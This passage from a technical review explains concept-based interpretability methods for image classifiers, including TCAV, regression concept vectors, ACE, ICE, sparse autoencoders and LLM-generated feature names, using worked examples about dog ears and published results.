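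$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

If the labelled ears cover 100,000 pixels, the map's regions cover 80,000, and the two overlap on 30,000, the IoU is 30,000/150,000, or 0.2. Bau and colleagues call a map a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

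To check the labels, people looked at the picture regions that activated each map most and judged whether a label described them. For the maps that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of human-written labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early CNN. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

A high IoU for "ear" would show that a map responds where ears are, but not whether it responds to a particular ear shape, because the outlines of a husky's ear and a beagle's ear carry the same label. A map that responded only to sharp tips would score lower on "ear" than a map that responded to every ear. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit cannot score well if its concept is missing from Broden. The size of the map's region also limits the score for coats. The region covers only 0.5% of all positions, so if coats covered 5% of the pixels, even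 a region entirely on coats would have an IoU of no more than 0.1.

To check whether single maps are the right thing to test, Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 maps of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random rotation, which preserves all the information in them. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so single maps match nameable concepts much more often than arbitrary mixtures do.

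A well-chosen mixture can still do better than any single map. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used the same thresholds $T_k$ but gave each map a weight $w_k$ and added up the weights of the maps that were active at a pixel:

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if that value is above one half. For each concept, training adjusts the weights to make the predicted regions match the labelled ones as closely as possible.

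In AlexNet, the mixtures of maps did better on average than the best single maps, and up to four times better for some colours. They outlined parts and materials best with 8 maps, objects with 16 and colours with 128. Many maps also helped to detect several unrelated concepts. So a map that responds to ears may be one of several that together represent them, and it may also respond to other things.

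### A direction for curliness

Outlines take a lot of work to draw, and some concepts, such as curliness, have no outline. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines a concept by a set of example pictures. For "curly", they suggest pictures of hairstyles and textures. Some of their experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

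Their method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". A program records a layer's activations for the concept pictures and for a set of random pictures, then fits a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activation pattern for picture $x$ and $h_c$ is the function by which the rest of the network turns that pattern into the score for class $c$, then the sensitivity of the score to the concept is

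$$S_c(x) = \nabla h_c(f(x))\cdot v.$$

$S_c(x)$ is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $S_c(x)$ is positive. A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept usually raises the class score, a score near 0 means that it usually doesn't, and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

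The method therefore addresses both encoding and dependence. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) use the accuracy of the boundary to judge encoding and the sensitivities to judge dependence.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the fit with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and testing whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

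The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same list of weights $w_c$ for every picture. The sensitivity, $w_c \cdot v$, is therefore also the same for every picture. It is positive for all of them or for none, so the TCAV score for a class can only be 0 or 1. In earlier layers, the gradient differs from picture to picture, so the score can take intermediate values.

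Kim and colleagues also fit boundaries between two related concepts. For instance, a boundary between pointed and drooping ears would exclude much of what all ears have in common, whereas a boundary between pointed ears and random pictures would include it.

The label is still yes or no. That is enough to record whether an animal has ears, but not how pointed they are, and Parikh and Grauman's tests showed that classifiers trained on such labels are a poor guide to degree. TCAV loses more information about degree because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take size into account.

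### From yes or no to a measurement

Pathologists who grade breast cancer look at how large, irregular and unevenly stained the cell nuclei are, and these properties all vary by degree. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) adapted TCAV to such properties by replacing the yes-or-no label with a measurement of the concept.

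For each picture $x_j$ in the probe dataset, a program computes the measure $c_j$, such as the average area of the nuclei, and records the activations $\Phi(x_j)$ of a layer. It then looks for the vector $v$ that predicts the measure best, by minimising

$$\sum_j \big(c_j - v\cdot\Phi(x_j)\big)^2.$$

This is ordinary least-squares regression. The resulting vector, called a regression concept vector, points in the direction in which the predicted measure increases fastest. The sensitivity is the same kind of derivative as in TCAV, but here $f(x_i)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class:

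$$S_i = \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \Phi(x_i)}\cdot v.$$

A positive value means that a small step towards a higher measure raises the probability, and a negative value means that it lowers it.

To summarise many sensitivities in one number, Graziani and colleagues define

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the sensitivities and $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviation. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measure that the regression captures. It reduces the score of a concept that the activations predict poorly. The second factor reduces the score if the effect varies a lot from picture to picture. They then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value among the concepts tested, so the strongest concept always ends up at 1 or −1.

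$Br$ can be positive or negative and uses the magnitude of each sensitivity as well as its sign, but it doesn't measure the size of an effect. For equal $R^2$, it is higher when the sensitivities are more consistent, meaning that their mean is larger relative to their standard deviation. Suppose the sensitivities to concept P have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and those to concept Q have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. P then scores four times as high as Q (a ratio of 2 against 0.5), although its average effect is a hundred times weaker.

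$R^2$ can also be misleadingly high. With 2,048 units and 300 pictures, least squares can usually fit any 300 measurements exactly, even random ones. Testing whether the activations predict the measure therefore requires pictures that were not used in the fit.

### Nuclei in breast tissue

Graziani and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. They trained it on more than 40,000 small image patches to recognise tumour tissue in lymph nodes, and it reached 92.4% accuracy. The concept measures came from 300 other patches of breast tissue, in which people had outlined the nuclei.

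The researchers computed six averages per patch. Three describe the size and shape of the nuclei: area, eccentricity (how elongated the ellipse fitted to each nucleus is) and the Euler coefficient (the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes). The other three are Haralick's texture measures: contrast between neighbouring pixels, correlation (how well one pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's) and angular second moment, which is high for uniform textures.

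Before fitting any vectors, the researchers compared the measures with the network's output. Contrast had the strongest correlation with the predicted probability of a tumour, at 0.41, while eccentricity had a correlation of −0.15. Squaring these correlations shows that contrast is associated with about 17% of the variation in the output and eccentricity with about 2%.

The sensitivities came from another 300 patches. Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75, meaning that a step towards higher contrast raised the tumour probability in three quarters of the patches, and its $Br$ was 0.25. Correlation had a stronger effect in the opposite direction, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a $Br$ of −1. Graziani and colleagues then repeated the calculation 30 times and tested whether the scores differed from those expected of a random direction, requiring a p-value of at most 0.01. The p-value is the probability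 of a difference at least this large if the direction were random.

| Average over nuclei | Property | p-value, TCAV | p-value, $Br$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | texture | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Correlation | texture | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Angular second moment | texture | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Area | size | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Eccentricity | shape | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Euler coefficient | pieces and holes | 0.01 | 1.0 |

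All three texture measures passed, but eccentricity, which measures how elongated nuclei are, didn't. The regression predicted eccentricity poorly, so there was no reliable direction along which to test whether the network depends on it. $Br$ is then close to zero because $R^2$ is one of its factors. The result is consistent with a network that relies on the texture of nuclei and ignores their elongation, but doesn't establish this. The network may not encode elongation, or it may encode it in a way that a linear regression misses.

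Eccentricity is also only one aspect of shape, and its average over all the nuclei in a patch can be normal even if a few are badly misshapen. Area, which depends on the outline rather than the texture inside it, did pass. The result supports only the narrow conclusion that this network's output responded consistently to the texture and size of nuclei and showed no detectable response to their average elongation.

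The same regression could use the eccentricity of dogs' ears or the contrast of their coats, but it would inherit the faults of those measures. If ears look narrower whenever a dog turns its head, a vector fitted to ear eccentricity will partly point towards turned heads.

### The effect of the probe pictures

A concept vector can mislead even if every label is correct. The invented networks A and B show how this can happen. Network A's cat score minus its dog score was $1-2s$, and network B's was $3p-2s-1$, where $p$ is pointedness and $s$ is snout length.

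Suppose a researcher uses cats as examples of pointed ears and spaniels as counterexamples. The simplest way to fit a concept vector is to subtract the spaniels' average activations from the cats'. The earlier values for the cat (0.9 and 0.2) and the spaniel (0.1 and 0.8) give the vector (0.8, −0.6), which points towards short snouts as well as pointed ears. The researcher could instead edit pictures of huskies so that only the ears differ.

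| Probe pictures | Concept vector | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and spaniels | (0.8, −0.6) | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| Huskies with pointed and drooping ears | (0.8, 0) | 0 | +2.4 |

With the first set, the test would wrongly indicate that pointed ears make network A favour "cat". Repeating the test with other cats and spaniels would give the same result every time, so a significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

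Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured how much the choice of pictures affects explanations in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023). They explained one scene classifier, a ResNet-18, using ADE20k and Pascal, which are both parts of Broden. Of the 123 units they labelled with Network Dissection, 60 received very different labels from the two parts. One unit was labelled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

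Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted concept vectors for 32 concepts, such as "box" and "ceiling", that occur in both ADE20k and Pascal. Each vector identified its concept well in the dataset it was fitted on. But the two vectors for the same concept were, on average, almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity below 0.1. They suspect that this is because the datasets differ. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The researchers recommend using probe pictures that resemble the network's training pictures.

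A concept vector can therefore classify well and still be untrustworthy. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stability score that multiplies how well the vectors separate a concept from others by how similar the vectors from repeated fits are, so the score is low if either is low.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' second objection concerns how easily a network can learn the concepts. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed first and infers the room from it, which would be odd if beds were harder to recognise than bedrooms. The researchers trained linear models to predict each concept from a network's activations. They scored each model by normalised average precision, which is high if the model ranks pictures with the concept above those without it.

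| Probe dataset | Median score, concepts | Median score, classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB bird attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

An explanation of "bathroom" (43.3%) used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which scored lower than "bathroom" itself. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while the concepts had only a linear model on top of features learned for another task. Noisy labels also lower the scores, and the CUB attributes have many. A low score is a good reason to distrust an explanation that uses the concept, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept.

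### Do repeated runs agree?

Random pictures are another source of variation, because each new sample of them gives a slightly different concept vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) write in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a user may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. Experiments with ResNet-50 and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" agreed with this, as did tests on newer networks, including vision transformers.

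The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, often fell at first and then levelled off, because some pictures have a sensitivity very close to zero. A tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of that sensitivity, which changes whether the picture counts towards the score.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues advise against this because each run would have fewer pictures and a noisier vector. Their model treats the measured sensitivity for one picture as its true value plus random error. The table shows the average share of positive votes under this model, with the standard deviation in brackets, for two concepts. One has no effect, and the other has a true sensitivity of twice the standard error of a vector fitted to all the pictures.

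| True effect | One vector from all the pictures | Average of ten vectors from a tenth each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.16) |
| Two standard errors | 0.98 (0.15) | 0.74 (0.14) |

Splitting makes the result for a neutral concept much steadier, as Wenkmann and Garreau say. But it also makes a real effect look weaker, lowering its score from 0.98 to 0.74.

Schnoor and colleagues propose using one vector and replacing the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about one half. For one choice of $\alpha$, the vote equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the data and no prior preference, but this probability doesn't measure how large the sensitivity is. However,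 if the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, no matter how many pictures go into the vector.

A concept vector can also be repeatable but misleading if the pictures are badly chosen. Wenkmann and Garreau cite 2025 work by Nicolson and colleagues, who found that vectors for related concepts are entangled, that concept vectors are inconsistent between layers, and that they can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. Using more random pictures would make a vector for "pointed ears" more repeatable, but it could still point towards short snouts.

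### Regions instead of directions

Using any concept vector means assuming that moving in its direction gives more of the concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) questions this assumption with an example of four animals. Tigers and zebras have stripes, and lions and cows don't. The example places their activations at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras and lions diagonally opposite cows. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can tell the animals apart, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones.

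This exact arrangement is unlikely in a layer with thousands of units, since a flat boundary can split four points into any two groups unless the points lie in one plane. But pictures of one concept may still form several separate groups, as pointed ears on cats, huskies and terriers might. A boundary fitted to only some of these groups may fail on new pictures.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore fit a curved boundary, using a classifier that classifies a new example by how close its activations are to those of labelled examples. The region on the positive side of the boundary is called the concept activation region. Their score for a class, TCAR, is the share of the class's examples whose activations fall inside this region. In their tests on handwritten digits, heartbeats and CUB birds, curved boundaries classified new examples much more accurately than flat ones. They then correlated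 the scores with the true share of examples in each class that showed the concept.

| Data | Correlation, TCAR | Correlation, TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This is good evidence that regions capture encoding better, but weaker evidence that they explain decisions better, because TCAR contains no derivative of the class score. Networks A and B have the same activations, so they would get identical TCAR scores for pointed ears even though only B uses the ears. TCAV is supposed to measure influence, so its scores need not match how often a concept occurs.

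Using regions also means returning to yes-or-no labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest splitting a property with several values, such as colour, into separate concepts. For the angle of an ear's tip, "40° to 60°" and "60° to 80°" would then be two unrelated concepts, and the method would not record that the first is sharper.

### Building the concepts in

Engineers can design a network to predict chosen concepts, rather than search for concepts in a finished network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each concept, such as 0.9 for pointed ears, and then computes the class from these scores alone. A user can see which scores led to the answer and correct one that is wrong.

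But someone has to choose the concepts. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) point out in *Concepts from Representations* that experts' lists take a lot of work and may leave gaps, while language models' lists often include things that no picture shows, such as the taste of a food. Long lists are also hard for people to use. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to find concepts in pictures, participants recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32.

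Bottleneck models can now be nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. Gong and colleagues start from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They express its activations for each picture as a weighted sum of a few named concepts and discard the remainder. Across 11 classification tasks, this method averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier that used the full activations.

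Accuracy doesn't show that a score measures the concept it is named after. In Saralajew and colleagues' bird model, outputs named after tails relied mostly on other parts of the bird. A score can also carry more information than its label, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model gives huskies 0.95 for "pointed ears" and terriers 0.65. Both scores mean "yes", but the last step can still separate the breeds with a threshold of 0.8. The explanation would mention pointed ears, although both breeds have them and the difference in scores may come from the muzzle or the coat.

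Researchers can look for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the last step and measuring how far the accuracy falls. A large drop means the model was using information in the decimals. Some of that information may be legitimate, because a score of 0.65 can also reflect an ear that is half hidden or only moderately pointed. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need labels that record how pointed the ear is.

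## Can a network's concepts be found without labels?

Tests with probe pictures start from a list of concepts, so they miss anything that nobody thought to label. In concept discovery, a program first searches the network's activations for patterns that recur across many pictures. A person or a language model then tries to describe each pattern in words.

### Clustering pieces of pictures

Later work usually starts from ACE ("automated concept-based explanations"), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE needs a trained classifier and some pictures of one class, and fifty pictures were enough in their experiments.

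The program first cuts every picture into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It does this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per picture, to capture both large and small features. In a picture of a dog, a large segment might contain the head, a medium one an ear and a small one a patch of fur. Fifty pictures yield 7,250 segments.

Next, the program enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the activations of a late layer. It groups segments with similar activations into clusters and discards segments far from their cluster's centre. Finally, it treats each cluster as a set of concept pictures and computes its TCAV score for the class. For a dog breed, the output might be a cluster of ears, a cluster of coat patches and a cluster of lawn, each with a score but no name.

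For pictures of basketball, the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures of basketball they inspected. Someone choosing concepts by hand might never have tested jerseys. Removing the five most important clusters from new pictures made the classifier, an Inception-V3 network, misclassify over 80% of the pictures it had previously got right.

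People found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants looked for the odd one out among six image patches and were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what to call the clusters. When they described a cluster in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", and both descriptions fit the patches.

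ACE also discards part of an ear's shape before clustering, because it stretches every segment to the input size without keeping its proportions. The upright elliptical ear with semi-axes of 30 and 15 pixels becomes a circle, and its eccentricity falls from 0.87 to 0. A slender ear and a round one can therefore end up in the same cluster. Ghorbani and colleagues say the comparison works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportions, but such a classifier may respond little to how slender an ear is.

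### Activations as sums of parts

A segment either belongs to an ACE cluster or doesn't, so ACE can't record that one ear shows more of a concept than another. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced the clusters with graded scores. Its method, ICE, uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each activation pattern as a sum of a few recurring parts.

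For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a hundred pictures give a table $V$ with 4,900 rows, one for each of the 49 positions in each picture, and 2,048 columns. The program looks for two smaller tables, $S$ and $P$, whose product comes as close to $V$ as possible:

$$V \approx SP,\qquad S \ge 0,\quad P \ge 0.$$

Each row of $P$ is a part, a direction in activation space. The entries of $S$ give the amount of each part at each position. With ten parts, ten numbers replace the 2,048 at every position. Parts can only add to each other because no entry is negative, and this tends to produce parts that people recognise. Zhang and colleagues give a dog's eye, mouth and ear as examples.

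Like a concept vector in ResNet-50's last layer, a part $p$ has the same importance for class $c$ in every picture, $p \cdot w_c$. This number doesn't always show which property of the ear matters. Suppose one unit responds to pointed outlines and another to short fur, and every ear in the pictures activates them in the ratio 2 to 1. A single part, $p = (2, 1)$, reproduces these activations perfectly, and its heat map highlights the ears.

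| Classifier | Weight for pointed outline | Weight for short fur | Importance of the ear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses fur | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Both classifiers would get the same explanation, with the same ears highlighted and given the same importance. To separate ear shape from fur type, the program would need pictures in which the two vary independently, including some of pointed ears with long fur. But Zhang and colleagues factorised the pictures of one class at a time in their tests, and dogs of one breed tend to have similar ears and coats.

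With the factorisation, a program can check how much information the parts leave out by multiplying $S$ by $P$, feeding the result to the rest of the network and comparing the predictions with the original ones. Accuracy fell by 2–5% with 30 or more parts, and fell more when clustering was used instead of factorisation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the parts. Each of the 157 participants saw pictures with one concept highlighted and chose the matching one from five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The clusters in this comparison came from positions in the feature maps, not from image segments as in ACE.

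| Network and pictures | Correct, factorisation | Correct, clustering |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-50, CUB birds | 81.1% | 78.6% |

Only the difference for Inception-V3 was statistically significant. When participants described the concepts in one or two words, their descriptions were about equally similar for both methods.

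All five candidates came from the same class, so someone who saw a highlighted husky ear had to tell it apart from parts such as a husky's nose or leg, but never from a beagle's ear. People could do well by recognising the part, without knowing whether the concept was its shape, colour or fur.

### Features that are rarely active

With only ten parts per class, all the properties of an ear may have to share one part. A sparse autoencoder has more room. It is a small network that rewrites each activation pattern $x$ as a combination of features from a long list, often longer than the list of units:

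$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),\qquad x \approx \sum_k u_k v_k.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, $u_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, and $v_k$ is its direction in the activation space. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions so that the sum comes close to $x$ while few features are active at once. One common version keeps the largest few values of $u$ and sets the rest to zero. Upright ears and hanging ears could then each have their own feature, but training does not guarantee this.

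Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models and have since applied them to vision models. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts them inside an image classifier. The later layers receive only the sum of the autoencoders' features, so a picture can affect the decision only through those features. The classifier also uses B-cos layers, whose output for any given picture is an exact weighted sum of their input. As a result, the features' contributions add up to the class score. For a picture of a school bus, a feature for yellow contributed 4.3% of the score. An ordinary ResNet-50 lacks B-cos layers, so its class scores can't be broken down exactly in this way.

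The features are shared between classes, and some have no counterpart in existing labels. One responded to the blaze on a dog's face, a pale stripe between the eyes. The part labels in the comparison dataset were too coarse, so the feature's IoU would be low even if it picked out the blaze perfectly.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure consistency without part labels. They use DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, to represent each pixel of a picture as a list of numbers. For each picture in which a feature is active, they average these lists, giving more weight to pixels that contributed more to the feature. The feature's consistency is high if the averages from different pictures point in similar directions. They then subtract the consistency of a made-up feature with random pixel weights to get the C²-score. By this measure, their features were more consistent than those of earlier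 methods, and they report that users also found the features easier to interpret.

A consistent feature can still be ambiguous. If a feature responds only to upright, triangular, short-haired ears, the pictures that activate it will look very much alike, and any of the three properties could be causing the response. The score also depends on which differences DINOv2 captures. If DINOv2 represents all dog ears similarly, a feature for pointed ears will score no better than a feature for ears in general.

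The activation of a "pointed ear" feature also doesn't measure how pointed an ear is. FaCT adds up a feature's activation over all positions. If the feature has a value of 0.5 wherever there is a pointed ear, an ear that covers two positions gets a total of 1 and an ear that covers four gets a total of 2. The second ear may have a higher total only because the dog stood closer to the camera.

### What people see in the highlighted areas

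In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) asked people to name what two cat-and-dog classifiers, a VGG16 and a ResNet-18, had learned. Their program groups feature maps instead of image pieces. It cuts each picture into patches, runs them through the network one by one and records which patches activate each map most. It then groups the maps that respond most strongly in the same places across 512 pictures. This produced 9 groups for VGG16 and 11 for ResNet-18.

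The grouping depends only on location, so maps for the colour and the outline of a cat's ear would probably end up in one group.

To show what a group of maps responds to, the program switches off all the other maps and covers parts of a picture. It then brightens the areas that, when covered, most change the picture's rank among pictures of its class. Twenty-four people, 11 of them computer experts, looked at 16 such pictures for each of 12 groups and said which part of the animal was brightest. For each group, one or two of the 13 possible answers received most of the votes, usually the eyes or the muzzle. Experts and non-experts largely agreed.

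This is good agreement about places, which is all participants were asked about. But the places sometimes differed between the two animals. For one group in VGG16, participants named the ears in cats but the muzzle and eyes in dogs, so "ear detector" would be a poor name for that group.

In a second test, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on just 50 dark cats and 50 beige dogs, so that it could use fur colour as a shortcut. Participants compared highlighted pictures from this network and the normal one, and chose the network that seemed to highlight only the parts that matter for telling cats from dogs. They picked the normal network in 77% of comparisons. The highlighting therefore helped people notice that something was wrong with the other network, but they didn't have to say what, and they could not have learned from a bright patch on a dog's back that the problem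 was colour.

### Names from a language model

Language models can name many features quickly, and researchers can ask them for properties as well as parts. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) present a program that uses the method of Achtibat and colleagues to find the five feature maps of VGG16 that contributed most to a prediction. The program collects example pictures for each map and highlights the relevant areas. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles text and images, then describes what the examples have in common.

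For a picture of an American chameleon, the five names were "lizards", "elongated shapes with distinct edges", "elongated green leaves or stems", "rough, scaly texture" and "circular holes or openings". These included shapes and a texture, which the answers in the cat-and-dog study did not.

GPT-4o next explains how each name relates to the picture, following lenient instructions. The highlighted area may show the named thing, something that shares visual features with it, or something that often occurs alongside it. The name is a mismatch only if none of these applies. In a picture of a cheeseburger, the map named "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns" highlighted French fries, and GPT-4o explained this by their similar shape. That may well be correct, but under such lenient instructions GPT-4o could also give a plausible explanation for a bad name.

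Twenty-one volunteers rated the names for eight pictures. They agreed in 78% of the ratings that the name described a pattern shared by the example pictures. They agreed in only 61% that it identified the highlighted area in the original picture, and disagreed in 26%. Agreement was higher for the map that contributed most, at 94% for the shared pattern and 85% for the highlighted area. For the other four maps, agreement about the highlighted area was between 52% and 58%.

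The volunteers judged one proposed name at a time. If the examples are all long green lizards, someone who agrees with "lizards" may agree just as readily with "green skin" or "long bodies". Choosing between these names would require pictures that show some of these properties without the others.

### Starting from the words

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) avoid the naming problem by choosing the names first. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, and a text-prompted segmentation program then looks for them in the pictures. For the golden retriever, the list included "floppy ears" and "wavy fur", but also "friendly expression", which is hard to outline. The method drops attributes that the program finds in fewer than 15% of the class's pictures, and sets a minimum for how much of the object the attributes must cover. This left 189 concepts for a collection of dog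 breeds.

For each remaining concept, the program averages the activations of 100 segments that show it and subtracts the average for 100 segments that show other concepts. The difference is the concept vector. As with TCAV, the counterexamples determine whether a vector for "floppy ears" represents floppiness or just ears.

Suppose one unit responds to any ear and another to drooping shapes. A floppy ear then has the activations (1, 1), a pointed ear (1, 0), and a nose or a paw (0, 0). The dot product of a concept's vector and an ear's activations gives the ear's score for that concept.

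| Counterexamples | Vector for "floppy ears" | Score of a floppy ear | Score of a pointed ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noses and paws | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Pointed ears | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

When the counterexamples are noses and paws, a pointed ear scores half as high as a floppy one, although it isn't floppy at all. Elisha and colleagues draw their counterexamples from other concepts in randomly chosen classes, so few are likely to be pointed ears. They also describe a stricter option that leaves out any concept with activations similar to the target's, and report that it improves the vectors by their measures. For floppy ears, this option would tend to remove the counterexamples that isolate floppiness, such as pointed ears.

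ConEx then measures how much a concept matters by blacking out the area where the program detects it. If the probability of "golden retriever" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the concept gets a weight of 0.25. But blacking out an ear hides its colour and fur as well as its droop, so the fall in probability doesn't show how much each one matters.

In one study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right one of five candidates 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% with ACE. The candidates came from a single class, so the result shows that ConEx's concepts are easier to recognise than ACE's, but not that people or the network can tell floppy ears from pointed ones.

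### Testing the words with new pictures

A description such as "the classifier prefers dogs with floppy ears" implies a prediction that a program can test. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a system that tests such descriptions using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model proposes an attribute, generates or edits pictures to test it, and checks the classifier's scores. Once the model has settled on a description, a second copy writes two sets of prompts for an image generator. Both sets describe the same kind of object, but only one includes the attribute. If the classifier's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, the system revises its description and starts again. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds, but most runs ended after two to four.

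In one case, the system first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by "educational settings". The new pictures showed that bears scored highest when a child was playing with them, so the system changed its description. None of the naming methods above would have caught this error, because they don't search for pictures that contradict the name.

To test how often the descriptions are right, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial classifiers that each depend on a known attribute. Each classifier combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers its score if the attribute is missing. For example, a vase classifier might give a full score only to ceramic vases. When the dependence was strong, another language model judged the system's description closer to the truth than a competing method's in 59–62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no advantage. The only attributes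 of the object itself were colour and material, so the benchmark has no close equivalent of ear shape.

Combinations of attributes were harder to identify. Among five classifiers that required two attributes together, such as one for a wooden bench on a beach, the system identified both attributes in four. Among five that accepted either attribute, it identified both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A dog classifier may well work this way, accepting either floppy ears or a wavy coat as evidence for a spaniel. The samples are small, and newer language models may do better.

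The test pictures can also mislead in the same way as badly chosen probe pictures. Given the prompts "a dog with floppy ears" and "a dog with pointed ears", the generator may draw mostly spaniels and beagles for the first and huskies and shepherds for the second. Asking for a beagle with pointed ears would help, but Li and colleagues warn that the method is less reliable for rare things because it depends on the quality of the generated pictures. Editing one picture of a beagle is a cleaner test, provided that the edit changes only the ears.

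## How can an image generator show what a unit has learned?

Changing only a beagle's ears in an image requires a generator with separate controls for separate visible properties. Some generators come fairly close to this, and researchers use them in two ways. They can adjust one of the generator's controls and see how the classifier's answer changes, or they can change one unit's activation in the classifier and compare the images the generator produces before and after. If the ears become more pointed and everything else looks the same, the unit probably has something to do with pointed ears.

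A program could also adjust the pixels directly, without a generator, until the classifier's answer changes. But this often produces an adversarial example, a picture that looks the same to people as the original even though the classifier's answer is different. A generator restricts the search to pictures that resemble photographs, so people are more likely to see what changed.

### Codes for pictures

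Most of the generators used in this work are generative adversarial networks (GANs). Engineers train two networks against each other. The generator turns lists of random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator classifies pictures as generated images or real photographs. After training, similar lists produce similar pictures, so changing a list in small steps changes the picture gradually. Each list is called a code, and the space of all codes is the generator's latent space.

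StyleGAN, a family of GANs, has more than one such space. A first network turns the random numbers $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, a point in "W-space". Each layer of the generator computes "styles" from $w$ by taking weighted sums, and these styles control the layer's output. The space of these styles is called StyleSpace. In StyleGAN2, a single style coordinate often controls a single visible attribute, so there may be a coordinate for pointed ears.

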